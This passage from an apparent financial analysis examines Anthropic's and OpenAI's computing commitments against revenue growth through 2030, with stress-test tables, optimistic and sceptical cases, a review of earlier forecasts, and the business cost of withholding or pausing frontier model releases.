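|---|---|---|
| 47% | $195bn | 36% |
| 23% (half) | $117bn | 60% |
| 12% (a quarter) | $91bn | 78% |
| None | $68bn | 104% |

Anthropic's growth could therefore halve over the next year and committed computing would still stay close to its third-quarter share of revenue. Growth of 23 per cent a quarter could not last until 2030, because quarterly revenue would by then exceed $500 billion, so the longer test uses yearly growth rates. It assumes that all other costs stay at a third of revenue, about their third-quarter level excluding the donation charge.

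| Growth per year | Revenue, October 2026 to December 2030 | Commitments as a share of revenue | Left after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | $780bn | 58% | +$68bn |
| 24% | $484bn | 93% | −$129bn |
| 12% | $376bn | 120% | −$201bn |
| None | $288bn | 157% | −$259bn |

To keep computing costs at 58 per cent of revenue, Anthropic has to grow by about 48 per cent a year, roughly as much as it grew in the third quarter alone. At half that rate, it would fall $129 billion short, which it could cover with the $131 billion it held in late October and the roughly $91.6 billion, before fees, that its listing added. With no growth, it would run out of cash before the end of 2030 unless it raised more or cut its bills.

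Anthropic can cut some of its spending commitments. The total appears to include the SpaceX agreements at their $120.5 billion maximum, and leaving those agreements in 2027 would save roughly $100 billion. The no-growth shortfall would then be about $160 billion, less than the company's cash. Anthropic could also sublet spare capacity, though few other companies would want it if demand for AI had stalled.

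However, the test leaves out some payments Anthropic will owe. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports estimated payments of $150 billion to $175 billion outside the stated total. If the higher amount all fell due by the end of 2030, the revenue needed would rise from $183 billion to $254 billion a year. Anthropic will also probably sign new contracts if it grows, so its spending in a good year would be well above the committed minimum.

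Amodei described Anthropic's version of this test in December 2025. He said that too little capacity would send customers to competitors and too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay, so it plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If it still follows that rule, the company sees only about a one-in-ten chance that revenue will fall short of its commitments. Outsiders can't check this, and Anthropic has signed most of its commitments since he spoke.

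OpenAI would do worse on a similar test. Its plan to spend $750 billion through 2030 implies spending about $175 billion a year from 2027. To keep that at 58 per cent of revenue, OpenAI would need revenue of about $300 billion a year, six times its October run-rate. But the plan includes computing that OpenAI has not yet contracted for, so it could spend less.

xAI's risk runs the other way, because SpaceX owns most of the chips and has already paid for many of them. SpaceX would lose about $3.1 billion a month if Anthropic left, while its depreciation continued. Google and Meta also have long leases, but they can use spare chips for search and advertising, and the profits from those businesses would cover the rent.

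### The optimistic case

The strongest evidence for the optimists is revenue growth. You and Bye find that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. Their combined revenue run-rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The combined figure doesn't count business that Anthropic won from OpenAI as growth. October estimates for the two companies total about $130 billion, so growth has continued since August.

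This growth could still be a one-off. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough for everyday work around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and that sales growth may slow once programmers have adopted them. The same happened after ChatGPT, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold to $1 billion a year in 2023, then only tripled in 2024.

The disagreement is about whether each better model brings a new wave of adoption or companies are adopting AI only once. If there is only one wave, growth will slow as the market fills, even if the models keep improving. You and Bye don't claim to know which is right. They calculate that if the labs' revenue tripled every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years, so growth must slow by then unless AI transforms the economy. Anthropic's revenue doesn't need to grow nearly that fast to cover its commitments,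 so the company could still pay for them if growth slowed sharply.

Optimists such as Mowshowitz also call Anthropic profitable because its operations bring in cash, and the company has spent little of what it has raised. But even with the proceeds of the listing, its cash equals only about half of what it owes by the end of 2030. That is enough for several bad years, provided customers still pay for most of the computing. The argument doesn't apply to OpenAI, which needs new money to cover its losses.

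Demand also seems to exceed supply. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought half its computing at short notice and at high prices, which it is unlikely to have done without customers or urgent research waiting. Dina reports that TechCrunch thought the resulting fall in margins was probably temporary, because cheaper long-term capacity is on its way. However, chip rents fell in late November, so the shortage may already be easing.

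Sceptics reply that demand is high only because investors are subsidising prices. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* claimed early in 2026 that labs lose money on every complex query, and quoted May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, who expects the labs to raise prices after they go public. Anthropic's results contradict this for its average customer, since serving tokens took only 15 per cent of revenue, though its heaviest subscribers may still cost more than they pay. The criticism fits OpenAI better, because it serves far more free users and doesn't yet know how many of them would pay or accept advertisements.

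### The sceptical case

Anthropic has agreed to pay its suppliers much more than its customers have agreed to pay it. At the end of September, its contracts for future sales came to $13.8 billion, about a fifth of the computing payments due over the following year. Many customers can also leave at short notice, and Kahn quotes the company's warning to investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

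Anthropic is trying to close this gap by offering lower token prices to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. The value of its signed contracts rose by 28 per cent in the third quarter, from $10.8 billion in June, but revenue grew faster. The best reply to the sceptics is that customers without contracts have mostly stayed, even when Anthropic's models fell behind its rivals' in the third quarter.

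Customer concentration is a smaller worry than it was in 2025, when two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's prospectus does not name them, but QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026) repeats a guess by investors that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both also offer rival models, so they could switch their users to those models without losing them. Anthropic now depends more on its cloud partners, which handle a large part of its sales. Two of them, Google and Microsoft, also sell competing models.

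Cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more serious threat. In May, output from DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost customers less than a third as much as output from the leading American models. If a free model became good enough for most work, the labs would have to cut their prices. If Anthropic had halved its prices in the third quarter and customers had doubled their use, revenue would have stayed at $17 billion, but the cost of serving tokens would have risen from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion. The operating loss would have grown from $0.6 billion to about $3.1 billion. If customers had not increased their use, the loss would have been about $9 billion.

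The threat has not cost Anthropic much so far. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million, or 3.5 per cent, off third-quarter revenue. The switching costs that PitchBook describes explain part of this. Companies may also find it worth paying several times more per token when a mistake would waste an engineer's afternoon. Both explanations would weaken if open models were only weeks behind the best closed ones instead of months.

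Companies may also spend less on AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40 per cent reported savings below 10 per cent from AI. Altman called corporate concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", and an early Anthropic investor said that companies were starting to notice how much they spend on Claude. The survey measured cost savings, so it did not capture gains at companies that used AI to build more products with the same staff. Anthropic's sales growth slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent in the quarter after these warnings. Sales kept rising, and the estimated October run-rate was about 18 per cent above the third-quarter average.

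Anthropic says in its filing that it expects its growth rate to decline over time and to fluctuate. The stress test suggests that a gradual decline would be manageable. A sudden stop would be much more dangerous, because most of the following year's computing bills would already be fixed.

The labs also depend on investors who finance the whole industry. Goldman Sachs expects $7.6 trillion of capital spending on AI between 2026 and 2031, according to Research & Development World, or nearly $1.3 trillion a year. Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, estimates that the entire generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, less than a sixth of that annual spending. The comparison somewhat understates the returns, because chips earn money for several years and many of them rank search results or choose advertisements. But if investors judged the returns too low, they would stop lending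 to the smaller cloud companies first, and the labs would lose some of the capacity they had ordered. That would also reduce the labs' bills, so a shortage of finance would slow Anthropic's growth before it threatened the company's survival. OpenAI would suffer sooner, since investors still pay for part of its running costs.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

| Forecast | What has happened since |
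|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue in 2028: about $190bn to $200bn | Run-rate of $65bn in July 2026 and about $80bn in October |
| Anthropic's server rental through 2029: $180bn | Commitments of $451.6bn from October 2026 to the end of 2030 |
| Anthropic's first profits: 2028 | Operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, then a loss |
| OpenAI's cash burn in 2026: $14bn | Adjusted operating losses of about $28bn by the end of September |
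| OpenAI's computing through 2030: $665bn | Forecast raised to about $750bn |

Anthropic's 2028 revenue projection appears in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, which adds that gross margin has to rise from 44 to 70 per cent. Because the run-rate in July was already a third of the projection, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* judged the company likely to be on track. If the projection is right, Anthropic can pay its commitments comfortably, but in the stress test's 48 per cent growth path, 2028 revenue is only $142 billion.

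The forecast of OpenAI's cash burn comes from Axios, and the first-quarter loss comes from Augment. Cash burn and operating losses are only roughly comparable, because cash burn leaves out some costs and includes spending on equipment. Even so, a loss of twice the forecast with a quarter of the year left suggests that OpenAI has spent much more than it expected, as it did in 2025.

Anthropic has beaten its revenue forecasts, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have consistently spent more than they forecast. Higher revenue has largely paid for the extra spending at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. Because the labs have tended to order more computing after good news, a forecast of higher revenue is weak evidence that profits will rise.

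Anthropic needs more revenue to justify its share price than to pay its bills. PitchBook's estimate of the revenue required for a $965 billion valuation, scaled up in proportion, implies that a $1.5 trillion valuation would require $540 billion to $700 billion of revenue in 2030. Growth of 48 per cent a year would bring in about $310 billion. Anthropic could therefore pay all its suppliers and still badly disappoint its shareholders, which would make it harder to raise money for the next round of computing.

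### What it costs to withhold a model

All these calculations assume that the labs sell the models they develop. Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some of them think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also discussed keeping frontier models for internal use, or selling products built on them for fields such as science and mathematics without giving customers direct access to the models.

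A lab saves the cost of developing a model if it decides not to train it, but not if it trains the model and then withholds it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* makes a similar distinction between a planned pause, which takes effect before a model's release, and the US government's order of 12 June 2026, which suspended Anthropic's two most powerful models. A company hit by such an order loses the revenue from models it has already paid to develop.

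A delay can cost almost as much as a cancellation. In the earlier example, a $3 billion model earns back its cost over a year, with its earnings halving every six months as rivals catch up. If the lab releases it three months late and the rivals keep to their schedules, the lab loses the three best months, which were worth 39 per cent of the total, or about $1.2 billion. A six-month delay loses two-thirds. If every lab delayed equally, each would still earn the full amount, but later.

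The lab also loses sales from its existing models as they age. Anthropic's older models earned about 28 per cent less in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first. If the company released nothing for two quarters and all its revenue fell at that rate, quarterly revenue would drop from $17.0 billion to $12.2 billion. Its computing commitments come to about $17.7 billion a quarter over the coming year, and its other costs are nearly $6 billion a quarter, so it would lose about $11 billion a quarter. This probably overstates the loss, because some customers left the older models for newer Claude models and would have stayed if there had been none. Anthropic could cover such losses from its cash for several quarters. OpenAI already loses that much while releasing new models regularly, so it is less able to pause releases.

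Anthropic has withheld a model before without obvious harm to its business. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos, the first model it had publicly judged too risky to release (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*). Revenue more than doubled that quarter, and the company's valuation rose sharply. This is weak evidence that Anthropic can withhold models without losing business, because customers could still buy other Claude models that were among the best available.

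The government's suspension of its models in June may have done more damage. Sales growth slowed soon after, in the third quarter, but the accounts don't separate the suspension's effect from that of weaker models or customers' concerns about data. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that such orders could make OpenAI hesitate to release its next model and push foreign customers towards suppliers in their own countries.

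A lab that withholds a model from sale can still use it to write code, run experiments and design the next model, which may save more money than sales would have brought in. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI. Keeping the strongest model in-house would serve that plan, but it wouldn't bring in sales revenue to pay current suppliers. Anthropic also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of the model.

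Both labs say they will accept some delay for the sake of safety. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, which gives its directors legal room to put safety ahead of profit. Yet researchers at the labs told Mills they fear that executives will choose profits, and Anthropic's fixed bills of about $5.9 billion a month give it a stronger reason to release models.

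Slowing down would cost a lab much less if its rivals did the same. Anthropic has written that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing makes clear that the company won't slow down alone, because it thinks the limits would have to apply to the whole industry. Under a joint pause, no lab would lose customers to a better model, and current models would sell for longer. The labs would save money on research staff and on computing they had not yet ordered, but they would still owe rent on the chips they had reserved to train the next generation of models.
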